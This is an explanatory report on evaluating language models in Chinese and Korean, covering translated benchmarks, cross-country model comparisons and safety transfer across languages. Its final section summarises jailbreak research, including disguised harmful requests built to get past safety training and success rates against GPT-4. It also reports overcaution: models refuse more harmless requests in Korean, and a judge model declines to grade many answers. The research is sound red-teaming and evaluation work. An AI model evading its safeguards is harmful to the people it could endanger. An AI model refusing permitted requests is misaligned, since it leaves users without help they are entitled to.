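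Human translations can be rated less accurate than a model's. When Xuan and colleagues had native speakers translate the same sample into Japanese, other translators rated the accuracy of the human versions 4.24 and the model's versions 4.60. The questions cover 14 disciplines, and few translators know the technical terms in all of them.

Older or cheaper translations were worse. The KMMLU team checked machine-translated MMLU questions and found that about 14% of the Korean ones sounded unnatural. For other languages, *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) reports that professionals edited 38.5% of the Google translations in the set they worked on. An edit may only improve the style, so this is not an error rate.

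BenchMAX provides the clearest evidence of what such faults do to scores. Huang and colleagues tested models on raw Google translations and again on the versions that native speakers had corrected. These are the averages across languages for Qwen2.5 72B:

| Task | Google Translate | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 71.5 | 80.8 |
| Completing code | 50.4 | 78.6 |
| Science questions | 36.9 | 39.4 |
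| Choosing tools | 26.7 | 61.8 |

The raw translation lowered the average score by only 2.5 points on science questions but by 35 on tool use, which is more than any language gap in the MMLU-ProX table. A researcher who used the raw translation would have blamed the model for most of that 35-point loss. The averages include languages such as Telugu and Swahili, so the loss in Chinese or Korean may have been smaller. Huang and colleagues also tested three models on their own Chinese translations. The models scored at least as high as on the human versions in maths, but only 90 to 98% as high in science.

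### Answer keys and grading

A wrong answer key distorts the measured gap with English more when the error arises in translation than when it was already in the English original. Translators copy an original error into every language, so it lowers all the scores alike and changes the gap little.

In one BenchMAX item, the model must write an advertisement without the words "mileage" and "fuel". In the Chinese version, the forbidden words are 里程 and 燃料, and the grading program must search for exactly these two. If it searches for 燃油, another word for fuel, instead, it may pass an answer that breaks the rule. When Huang and colleagues translated such instructions directly, their software could recover only 68% of the restricted keywords in Chinese. Putting markers around the keywords before translation raised this to 93%.

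Grading can also fail when a model phrases its answer in an unexpected way. On MMLU-ProX, Llama 4 Scout scored 71.2 in English, 40.2 in Chinese and 42.0 in Korean. A gap of about 30 points is implausible for a model that did well in German (66.6). The grading program for KMMLU-Pro probably missed many of this model's answers, and the same may have happened here. GPT-4o's scores of 59.9 in English, 64.6 in Chinese and 45.8 in Japanese also look wrong.

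To reduce this problem, OpenAI's grading program for MMMLU looks for several translations of the word "Answer". Anyone who finds a very large gap should read a few dozen of the replies before concluding that the model is bad at the language.

### Whose knowledge does the test cover?

MMLU remains an American exam even when it is translated perfectly. To measure how much this matters, Singh and colleagues had 200 annotators review 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject, and say whether a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. They counted a question as culturally sensitive if most of its annotators said yes to any of the three.

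The share was 28% overall, 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and mathematics. One such question concerns voting behaviour in the United States. Another is about the implicit costs of a "Mom & Pop" business, an American expression for a small family shop. The economics is the same in Korea, but a literal Korean translation of the phrase would puzzle readers.

Among the culturally sensitive questions, 86.5% of the culture labels were Western and only 3.1% were East Asian, while 64.5% of the region labels were for North America. Most of the cultural knowledge tested by the Korean version of MMLU is therefore about the United States, and a model can learn it far more easily from English text than from Korean text.

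Singh and colleagues released the questions in 42 languages as Global-MMLU, taking the Chinese and Korean text from MMMLU. They then ranked 14 models on all the annotated questions, on the culturally sensitive ones alone, and on the neutral ones alone. In Chinese, 4 models changed rank on the neutral questions and 12 on the sensitive ones. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B moved the most, falling three places on the sensitive questions. In Korean, 6 models changed rank on each subset, all by one place.

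These shifts are evidence that the choice of questions affects a ranking, but culture may not be the main reason. Science and mathematics make up a third of the annotated questions but only 2.9% of the sensitive ones, which alone would lower the rank of a model that is good at maths and weaker in history. Qwen2.5 7B also fell three places in French, German, Hindi and Spanish, which fits this explanation. The sensitive subset has only about 800 questions, so closely matched models can also swap places by chance.

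Test makers can replace American places and institutions with local ones, a practice called transcreation that some safety benchmarks use. The questions then differ between languages, so the gap in scores again reflects differences in content as well as language.

### In which language does the model reason?

A model that reasons before it answers can read a question in Korean, think it through in English and reply in Korean. Its score then depends partly on how well it reasons in English.

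*Language Matters* (2025) describes an experiment on this. The researchers wrote the opening of the model's reasoning in a chosen language, which leads the model to continue in it. They then compared scores on MMLU questions:

| Model | Chinese questions, English reasoning | Chinese questions, Chinese reasoning | Korean questions, English reasoning | Korean questions, Korean reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
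| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 69.8 | 63.4 | 61.5 | 46.8 |
| Qwen-14B | 84.7 | 83.3 | 81.1 | 73.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 88.7 | 88.5 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.9 | 85.6 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Average | 83.0 | 80.2 | 77.6 | 71.2 |

On English questions, the four models averaged 83.0. The Korean gap was 5.4 points when they reasoned in English and 11.8 when they reasoned in Korean, so more than half of the 11.8-point gap came from the reasoning rather than from reading the question. The Chinese gap was zero with English reasoning and 2.8 points with Chinese reasoning. The zero is largely due to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which for unclear reasons scored 3.5 points lower on the English questions than on the Chinese ones. Without that model, the Chinese gap is about 1 point with English reasoning and nearly 4 with Chinese.

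Reasoning in Korean hurt the two stronger models much less. BenchMAX found a similar pattern. The smaller models it tested that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning tended to repeat themselves when reasoning in languages other than English. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version averaged 46.9 on maths across the 17 languages, compared with 63.4 for the original Llama. At 70 billion parameters, the same kind of training lowered the average by only a point.

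These are small open models from 2025, and the largest current ones may not lose as much. But a small published gap does not show that a model can reason well in Korean unless the developer also reports which language the model reasoned in. This matters to a Korean teacher who wants pupils to read the reasoning steps, or to a company whose staff have to check them.

### What each kind of test can answer

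Translating a benchmark is cheap. MMLU-ProX cost about $80,000, including model testing, or less than $3,000 for each language besides English. Translation also provides tests in languages for which nobody has written a large exam, and it allows a direct comparison with English. A translated test is the right tool for measuring how much worse a model performs when a user asks the same question in Korean instead of English. The result is fairly reliable for subjects such as algebra or chemistry, where the content hardly depends on the country.

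A translated benchmark cannot measure how well a model knows Korea or China. About a fifth of KMMLU's questions test such knowledge of Korea. Scores on a translated benchmark may also match users' preferences less closely than scores on an exam originally written in Korean or Chinese.

A parallel test cannot include concepts that have no counterpart in the other language. *Do Large Language Models Truly Understand Cross-cultural Differences?* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes them in a test in Chinese and Spanish, built around concepts that local scholars consider important. One is 缘 (*yuán*), roughly the affinity that brings people together, which the paper warns against equating with the Spanish *destino* ("fate"). Without added background knowledge, GPT-4o had the best average in Chinese, at only 41%.

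Testing a model on both translated and native benchmarks can help locate a weakness. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 93.3% of its English MMLU score in Korean, so a general difficulty with reading Korean can't explain its score of only 38.5% on the native HAE-RAE Bench.

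## Can models trained in different languages be compared?

After OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, analysts wanted to know how soon anyone else would match it. By autumn 2022, about a dozen models were candidates, including several from China and one from South Korea. The Chinese and Korean models were hard to compare with GPT-3 because they were trained mostly on Chinese or Korean text and tested by their developers on suites such as CLUE, while GPT-3's published scores came almost entirely from tests in English. When Naver announced HyperCLOVA in 2021, Jack Clark, OpenAI's former policy director, wrote that he was waiting for technical details to see if it was "truly comparable to GPT-3", as VentureBeat reported.

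Ding and Xiao (2023) made the most thorough attempt to compare Chinese models with Western ones, in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*. They studied 26 language and image models released between 2020 and 2022, and interviewed researchers at leading Chinese labs. They concluded that the best Chinese models were not far behind the best Western ones. They based this on indirect evidence, namely the models' size and their results on English or translated tests. They also collected figures on training compute, which is another indirect measure.

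### Parameter counts

Size seemed a reasonable substitute because performance had so far improved fairly predictably with size. By that measure, China caught up in 2021, when PanGu-α (207 billion parameters) and Yuan 1.0 (245 billion) both passed GPT-3 (175 billion).

Comparisons between models can go badly wrong, as they did with WuDao 2.0. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed lab, unveiled it in June 2021 as the world's largest model, with 1.75 trillion parameters. That was ten times as many as GPT-3 and 150 billion more than Google's Switch Transformer, according to *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (Du, 2021). In the South China Morning Post, Feng called it the world's most sophisticated language model, ahead of Google's and OpenAI's.

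Ding and Xiao point out that WuDao 2.0 was a family of models. Its language model, CPM-2, came in versions with 11 and 198 billion parameters. A model that matched images with text had 5.3 billion, and CogView, which generated images, had 4 billion. BAAI's claims that it had beaten OpenAI's and Google's image systems were about these smaller models, so the record size and the record scores belonged to different models. No paper clearly described a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, so outsiders had little to assess.

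Even a well-documented model of that size would be hard to compare with GPT-3. BAAI had built its training software for mixture-of-experts models. Many layers in these models contain a large number of alternative blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A layer with 64 experts, for example, might use only two for each token. GPT-3 uses all of its parameters on every token.

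### Training compute

A better measure is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. For a model that uses all its parameters, this is roughly

C = 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For GPT-3, it gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. The table shows compute as a multiple of GPT-3's. The figures are from Ding and Xiao, except for GLM-130B, where the formula gives a better estimate.

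| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training compute (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 1 |
| M6-10T (Alibaba) | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| PanGu-α | 207 | 0.2 |
| GLM-130B | 130 | 1.0 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | 260 | 1.0 |
| Yuan 1.0 | 245 | 1.1 |

Alibaba's M6-10T, a mixture-of-experts model, had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used only about 2% as much compute. PanGu-α, which the press described as a possible Chinese equivalent of GPT-3, used about a fifth as much compute as GPT-3 because Huawei's team stopped training it after 40 billion tokens.

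Estimates of compute can also be far off. Ding and Xiao list GLM-130B at 0.15 times GPT-3's compute, apparently because they counted 96 GPUs when the team used 96 servers with eight GPUs each. For ERNIE 3.0 Titan, the figure in their text is more than seven times the one in their table. The table above uses the larger figure, which is based on Baidu's own estimate. For the 204-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA that Naver announced, the estimate depends on how much of the 560-billion-token corpus Naver used. Training on all of it would take 2.2 times GPT-3's compute, while training on 150 billion tokens, as Naver did for the 82-billion-parameter version, would take 0.6 times.

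Even an accurate figure would measure only how much compute a developer used. In 2022 DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model showed that most large models had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. By DeepMind's formula, a developer could have matched GPT-3's training loss with a third of the compute, using a model of about 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens. GLM-130B and ERNIE 3.0 Titan were trained with about the same compute, yet GLM-130B did better on the CLUE tasks. Inferring from Yuan 1.0's compute that it was about as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English requires assuming that the two models had equally good training text and engineering.

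Training compute is more useful for ruling out that one model matches another. PanGu-α is very unlikely to have matched GPT-3, because it had a similar design and was trained with a fifth of the compute.

### English versions and translated tests

Some Chinese developers tested their models in English. An English version of Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 set a record on SuperGLUE, and BAAI tested its first GLM model on the same benchmark. But the English ERNIE was a different model from the Chinese one, trained on different text. Its record shows that Baidu could build a strong English model, not how good its Chinese model was. The score is also hard to compare with GPT-3's, because Baidu fine-tuned its model for the test and OpenAI did not.

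Developers of image models have used translation to compare models trained in different languages. Baidu used its own translation service to put English captions into Chinese, then compared its picture generator, ERNIE-ViLG, with OpenAI's DALL-E. A mistranslated caption would count against ERNIE-ViLG, so a win for ERNIE-ViLG is stronger evidence than a loss.

GLM-130B offers a cleaner test because the same weights handle both Chinese and English. In English, it beat GPT-3 by about one point on the exam benchmark MMLU and four on LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. This is fair evidence that a Chinese team had matched GPT-3 in English by August 2022, though the team chose which results to highlight. These scores do not show whether GLM-130B's Chinese was as good as GPT-3's English. Testing each model in its own language would not show this either, because equal scores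 on different exams, such as CMMLU in Chinese and KMMLU in Korean, do not mean that two models are equally good.

### Comparing predictions instead of answers

Every language model predicts the next token, so one could measure how well each model predicts ordinary text instead of giving it exams. The usual measure is the loss per token, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats, and lower is better.

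Two models' losses per token are comparable only if the models use the same tokenizer. A model with longer tokens makes fewer predictions for the same text, and each one is harder. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) illustrates this with models that give every token the same probability. Their loss is ln *V*, where *V* is the size of the vocabulary. The loss is 5.5 with 256 tokens and 10.8 with GPT-3's 50,257, so the model with the smaller vocabulary has about half the loss, although neither model has learned anything.

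The usual remedy is to spread the loss over characters instead of tokens and convert it to bits:

bits per character = loss per token / (ln 2 × characters per token)

Suppose two models are tested on the same Chinese article of 3,000 characters. Model A's tokens cover 1.5 characters on average, and its loss is 2.75 nats per token. Model B's tokens are one character each, and its loss is 2.20 nats per token. A predicts the article better, even though its loss per token is higher. A makes 2,000 predictions, for a total loss of 5,500 nats, while B makes 3,000, for a total of 6,600. In bits per character, A scores 2.75 / (0.693 × 1.5) = 2.64 and B scores 2.20 / 0.693 = 3.17.

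Researchers often divide by the number of bytes instead. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), a guide to testing, recommends this for comparing models with different tokenizers. Schaeffer and Koyejo object that the choice of tokenizer still affects the result. When they tested untrained models, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens gave the best bits per byte on English web text, but on Chinese they found no best size up to a million tokens.

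They also examined 85 versions of one network, which another researcher had trained with different tokenizers. Versions with fewer bits per byte tended to score better on a maths test, but the correlation was only −0.30, and there was no correlation on a grammar test. A weak correlation is not surprising, because the versions were similar in quality and their scores were noisy. Bits per character can probably still separate a good model from a much worse one, but a small difference is not good evidence that one model is better than another.

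### Why characters fail across languages

Bits per character is a fair measure only within one language, because a Chinese character carries more meaning than an English one. Suppose a sentence takes 100 characters in English and 30 in Chinese, and that an English model and a Chinese model each need 100 bits to predict their version. The English model scores 1.0 bits per character and the Chinese model 3.3, although they predicted the sentence equally well.

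*Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes an experiment with 50 small models, five for each of ten languages, including Chinese and Korean. Each model was trained on its own language's part of a parallel corpus, so the content was the same for all of them. Chinese consistently ranked last on bits per character and bits per byte. Loss per token mostly favored small vocabularies.

The same measures also gave odd results for BLOOM, an open multilingual model, in a comparison of four languages. BLOOM scored best in Russian on loss per token, although it had seen very little Russian. Its tokenizer cuts Russian into tiny pieces, many of which are easy to predict from the preceding piece. BLOOM scored worst in Chinese on bits per character, although Chinese had the second-largest share of the training text.

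The best available method is to add up the bits a model uses to encode a whole parallel text, without dividing by anything that depends on the language. This total ranked BLOOM's languages by how much training data each had. To compare GPT-3 with PanGu-α, a researcher would have measured GPT-3's total on the English side of a large set of translated sentences and PanGu-α's total on the Chinese side, then compared the two.

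Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, doubt that this is fair either. A model's loss depends on the wording as well as the meaning. "Do you know how to play chess" and "Can you play chess" are both good translations of the same Spanish question, but one may be much easier for a model to predict than the other, so the choice of translation could reverse the ranking.

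The experiments in *Apples to Apples?* suggest that this matters less for large samples. The rankings were unstable with up to 100 sentences but settled at around 500. English also stayed ahead of German with either of two independent translations, and even when the researchers picked the easier version of every sentence. They ran this check only on English and German, so the result is less certain for Chinese or Korean. A further problem is that one language may be harder to predict than another. The total would then partly measure the language, and more text would not fix this.

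The method also needs the probability of every token in the text, which many commercial services don't provide. It measures how well a model predicts text, so a chatbot that answers questions well could still score worse than a model that is good only at predicting text.

### How analysts rank models in 2026

The leading Chinese models now read English well, so analysts can give them the same tests as American models. Analysts mostly choose code, mathematics and agent tasks.

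A good example is the evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks on cybersecurity, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, none of them in Chinese. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (maths contest) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
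| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another programming language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

To combine such results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

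*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A program then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On the published scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek-V4-Pro solves half the time, Claude should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

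CAISI concluded that DeepSeek was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen for its own report, the gap was about two months. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible, though outsiders can't inspect the private ones. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. DeepSeek's model tied with GPT-5.5 on the maths contest but scored less than half as much on the hacking puzzles, so eight months is an average of very different gaps.

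Other estimates vary even more. A Mozilla report in September 2026 put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware. Bloomberg Intelligence measures the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that it fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. It fell again to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). This percentage depends heavily on the tests used. In the table above, DeepSeek's model trails GPT-5.5 by 6% on science questions and by 55% on hacking puzzles.

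Comparisons between models depend heavily on the task, as the results for Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 show. After Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), Axios reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. Five days later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Both results can be right, because the tests measure different skills.

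### What the rankings miss in Chinese and Korean

These rankings are informative enough for some users in Seoul or Shanghai, because Python is the same everywhere and the strongest models lose little accuracy when exam questions are in Korean.

English rankings can mislead for other tasks. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were one point apart on the English web-browsing test BrowseComp but about 16 points apart on the Korean K-BrowseComp. In South Korea's state programme, Motif 3 led the international index but got the lowest marks from Korean users. Yu Xiaohui, former president of a Chinese state research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models "can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks". This is plausible, but the Chinese SimpleQA scores only partly support it, and the usual rankings can't test it because they contain almost no Chinese-language material.

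A model can also behave differently in another language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on politically sensitive questions in 2025, the model's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The evaluation's main results table, which covers coding, science, maths and general knowledge, does not show this difference.

### What governments should ask

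These estimates affect policy. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) describes American AI policy as at a crossroads because of China's recent advances. Developers also have reasons to choose comparisons that flatter their models. Ding and Xiao found that Chinese labs often presented their models as a source of national pride, and any lab that wants funding or customers has a similar incentive.

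A government should therefore choose a measure that fits the decision it has to make. If it wants to know who could afford to train a frontier model, compute is the right measure, and the language hardly matters. If it is worried about cyberattacks, it needs agent tests like those on Kimi K3, and a high rank in web design should not reassure or alarm it. A Korean ministry choosing a model for its own staff needs tests written in Korean and the opinions of people who use the model at work. Which country is "ahead" depends on the case, so an analyst who gives the gap as a single number of months should at least name the tasks and the language behind it.

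## Does safe behaviour carry over from English to Chinese and Korean?

After pretraining, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, mostly with English examples. In 2023, researchers found that models refused less reliably in languages with little training data. One team got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time (cited in Gaikwad, 2026, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*). Chinese and Korean have far more text than those languages, so the early result is weak evidence about them. In newer results, some models are safer in Korean than in English, and others are less safe.

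### Separating the model, the language and the request

If a model gives more harmful answers in Korean than in English, its safety training may have carried over badly. The translated requests may also be unclear, or the model may recognise a few of them as dangerous only in English. The failure rate alone doesn't separate these causes.

To separate them, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used item response theory, the method from school testing that CAISI also used to rank models. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families on MultiJail, an older set of 315 requests in ten languages, including Chinese and Korean. They ran most of the models at four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations in all. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, and GPT-5.2 graded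 the 1.9 million responses as safe or unsafe.

The probability of a safe answer is

*P*(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

- θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language.
- β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ is the extra difficulty of the language, the same for every request.
- τ is the extra difficulty of this one request in this language.
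- α is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. Suppose a model has a θ of 2, and a request has a β of 0.5 and an α of 1. The model answers safely 82% of the time in English. If Korean has a γ of 0.3, the figure falls to 77%. If the request also has a τ of 1.2 in Korean, the figure falls to 50%, and most of the total fall comes from τ, which is specific to the request.

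A language that is harder overall would produce the same failures as one in which many individual requests are harder, so the responses alone cannot distinguish the two. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 requests with the most similar results across languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for them. For the other 275, the method keeps τ near zero unless the data clearly support a different value.

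They also tested the formula on responses it had not seen. When they hid all the responses in one language, it ranked a safe response above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time, while simpler methods based on each language's failure rate did no better than chance. When they hid all the responses from one model family, a plain table of past failure rates by request and language did slightly better than the formula.

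Of the 61 configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. These came from only three model families (all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two Claude ones), and many are the same model at different settings. Grok's failure rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A model can look safe in Bengali because it misunderstood the request, but this explained only about 2% of Grok's responses. On a second set of requests, XSafety, 22 configurations were again more vulnerable in English, though eight GPT configurations took the place of Grok ones.

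None of this shows that these models are safer in Korean or Chinese, which are not low-resource languages. The closest evidence is the share of the 275 requests that were harder in a given language even after the formula allowed for that language's general difficulty. This share was 17% to 27% for Chinese, Korean and five other languages, 34% for Swahili and 44% for Javanese.

Bad translation explains only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it explains some of the most extreme values. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found notable problems or worse in 11% of the translations they rated. In one case, a request about stealing a car had become one about warming it up. The speakers also looked at 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to an American institution. GPT-5.2 judged 45 of the 315 English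 originals in MultiJail to be harmless or mostly harmless, so a model that refuses every prompt is not behaving perfectly.

### Varying the language and the country separately

MultiJail keeps the same content in every language. But a person in Seoul who wants to cause harm would probably ask about Korean places and institutions, which a model may treat differently from American ones. ROK-FORTRESS, the Korean national-security suite released in May 2026, separates the effect of the language from the effect of the Korean setting.

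Of its 1,235 tasks, 565 mention nothing tied to a country and come in English and Korean. Lee and colleagues varied language and country independently in the other 670, so each has four versions, with an American and a Korean setting in both languages. Translators replaced each American agency, place or person with a Korean counterpart of similar role and scale. Most of the harmful requests are disguised to get around the model's safety training. Each harmful request also has a harmless partner on the same topic.

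Human experts wrote up to seven yes-or-no criteria for each task, six on average, and each criterion describes one kind of harmful content. Criteria have a weight of 1 for generic information, 2 for content that helps someone get past an obstacle, and 3 for content that could directly enable serious harm. For one answer, the risk is

*r* = Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of criterion *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer contains that content and 0 if it does not. A safe refusal gets zero. The model's risk score is the average of *r* over all tasks, multiplied by 100. Suppose a task has four criteria with weights of 1, 1, 2 and 3, and an answer meets the third and one of the first two. Its risk is 3/7, or 43%.

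Lee and colleagues tested 14 models: five closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, five open ones from American, Chinese and French developers, and four from Korean companies. Their risk scores ranged from about 6 to 51. On tasks not set in a particular country, switching from English to Korean lowered the score by an average of 10.2 points. On the other tasks, switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by 4.5 points, averaged over the two languages. Both effects are far too large to be due to chance, and both appeared in all four risk areas, including weapons and leaks of sensitive information.

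Refusals alone do not explain the drop. These are some of the results when Lee and colleagues counted only the requests that a model actually answered, in points:

| Model | Drop from Korean language | Drop from Korean setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.3 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.9 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3 | 5.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 28.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | −3.0 | 6.4 |
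| HyperCLOVA X | 19.0 | 5.0 |
| K-EXAONE | 14.8 | 12.1 |
| Average of all 14 | 9.9 | 3.8 |

Every model except Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3 gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English, and for those two the difference was small enough to be chance. Harmfulness dropped more than it did for most models in two of the Korean models, HyperCLOVA X and K-EXAONE, so the effect is not just due to unfamiliarity with the language. Korean answers also had less than half as many characters as English ones, and a shorter answer may meet fewer criteria. But each Korean character carries more information, and the drop remained when Lee and colleagues counted only whether an answer met at least one criterion.

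### Plain requests reverse the result for open models

Lee and colleagues then reduced every harmful request to one or two plain, undisguised sentences. The models complied with an average of only 9.6% of these requests, and the average difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 percentage points.

That small average combines two opposite effects. The five closed models complied 4.5 points less often in Korean than in English, while the five open models from outside Korea complied 6.0 points more often. HyperCLOVA X and Kakao's Kanana 2 complied 15.0 and 7.1 points less often in Korean, and the other two Korean models hardly changed. A test with only disguised requests would not have shown the open models' weakness, because on those requests they seemed much safer in Korean.

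One possible explanation is that the disguised requests worked less well in translation. Their English wording had been revised repeatedly until it worked on the American models Gemini, GPT, Claude and Llama, and translation may have spoiled whatever made it work. If so, the advantage of Korean should disappear when the requests are not disguised. It did disappear in the open models but not in the closed ones, so the closed models' results need another explanation.

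Lee and colleagues suggest that models are more cautious in Korean generally. In that case they should also refuse more harmless requests, and they do. The table shows the percentage of requests refused, with the disguised versions of the harmful ones:

| Version | Harmful, closed models | Harmful, open models | Harmless, closed models | Harmless, open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, American setting or none | 61.2 | 23.2 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
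| Korean, American setting or none | 65.9 | 26.5 | 11.3 | 5.9 |
| English, Korean setting | 63.7 | 25.4 | 10.9 | 6.7 |
| Korean, Korean setting | 68.2 | 29.2 | 14.7 | 7.9 |

With the setting unchanged, switching to Korean raised the closed models' refusal rates by 4.7 points on harmful requests and 4.3 on harmless ones. Much of the increase therefore looks like indiscriminate caution, which leaves Korean users with less help. With a Korean setting as well, the closed models refused 14.7% of harmless requests, about double the 7.0% in the first row. That comparison is slightly unfair because the first row also includes the tasks without a country. The rates would be lower in everyday use, since the harmless requests were deliberately written to be borderline.

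The open models refused harmless requests only 1.3 points more often in Korean, so general caution is a weaker explanation for them. Both explanations are probably right, each mainly for a different group of models.

### Korean studies that found the opposite

Two other Korean studies found that models were less safe when requests involved local content. In *CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), requests adapted to Korea got past models' safeguards more often than direct translations did. In tests with KSAFE-MM, the Korean suite with images, questions about Korean topics also got past safeguards more often than generic ones.

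These results only partly conflict with ROK-FORTRESS. They concern Korean content rather than the Korean language, so they do not contradict the 10-point drop. They do conflict with the 4.5-point drop from a Korean setting, but the three studies adapted their content differently. ROK-FORTRESS adapts American threats by swapping the names. KSAFE-MM uses new questions about sensitive Korean history and society, which an American safety team may never have considered, and its images give an attacker another way to attack the model. A language model generated CAGE's requests, which cover broader kinds of harm.

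A model trained to refuse help with an attack on an American building will probably also refuse if the building is in Seoul, but it may still fail to identify a harmful claim about modern Korean history. If so, safe behaviour can be expected to carry over to a Korean setting only for threats that look much the same everywhere.

### The older test, repeated

The early finding that models are less safe in low-resource languages came partly from MultiJail. Lee and colleagues reran MultiJail on 13 models, most of them newer. On average, 22.2% of answers were unsafe in the languages with the most training data and 24.5% in those with the least, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

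For GPT-5.2, o4-mini and two Claude models, the gap was at most half a point. Lee and colleagues write that every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was within one point, but they list a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. The gap was still large for some models, at 8.8 points for Mistral Large 3, 9.4 for a small EXAONE model from LG and 17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The rerun shows that the old problem has nearly disappeared in several leading models. It does not compare Chinese or Korean with English, because Chinese is in the same group as English, the one with the most data, and Korean is in a middle group that the comparison leaves out.

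### How far can a judge model be trusted in Korean?

All of these studies rely on LLM judges, models that grade other models' answers. If a judge overlooks harmful content more often in Korean than in English, the tested models will look safer in Korean than they are.

Lee and colleagues compared judges with human graders using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

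Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected from chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Two human graders agreed on 94.0% of the criteria, for a κ of 0.87, which is about the best one could expect from a model. These are some of the judges' scores against the humans:

| Judge | English original | Korean translation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
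| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Kanana 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The average κ across the 14 judges was 0.71 in English and 0.63 in Korean. Kanana 2 was the only judge that did not do worse in Korean. HyperCLOVA X graded poorly in Korean despite coming from a Korean company. Each figure is based on fewer than a hundred answers, so small differences between judges mean little. Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate judge in English, refused to grade more than a fifth of the answers.

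A researcher who picks the judges on English answers may pick the wrong ones for Korean. The best panel of three for English answers had an F1 of 88.2 on them but only 75.4 on the version written in Korean with a Korean setting. Lee and colleagues chose a panel with more even scores, made up of o4-mini, Kimi K2 and HyperCLOVA X, and used the majority verdict. All three are among the tested models, so they graded some of their own answers.

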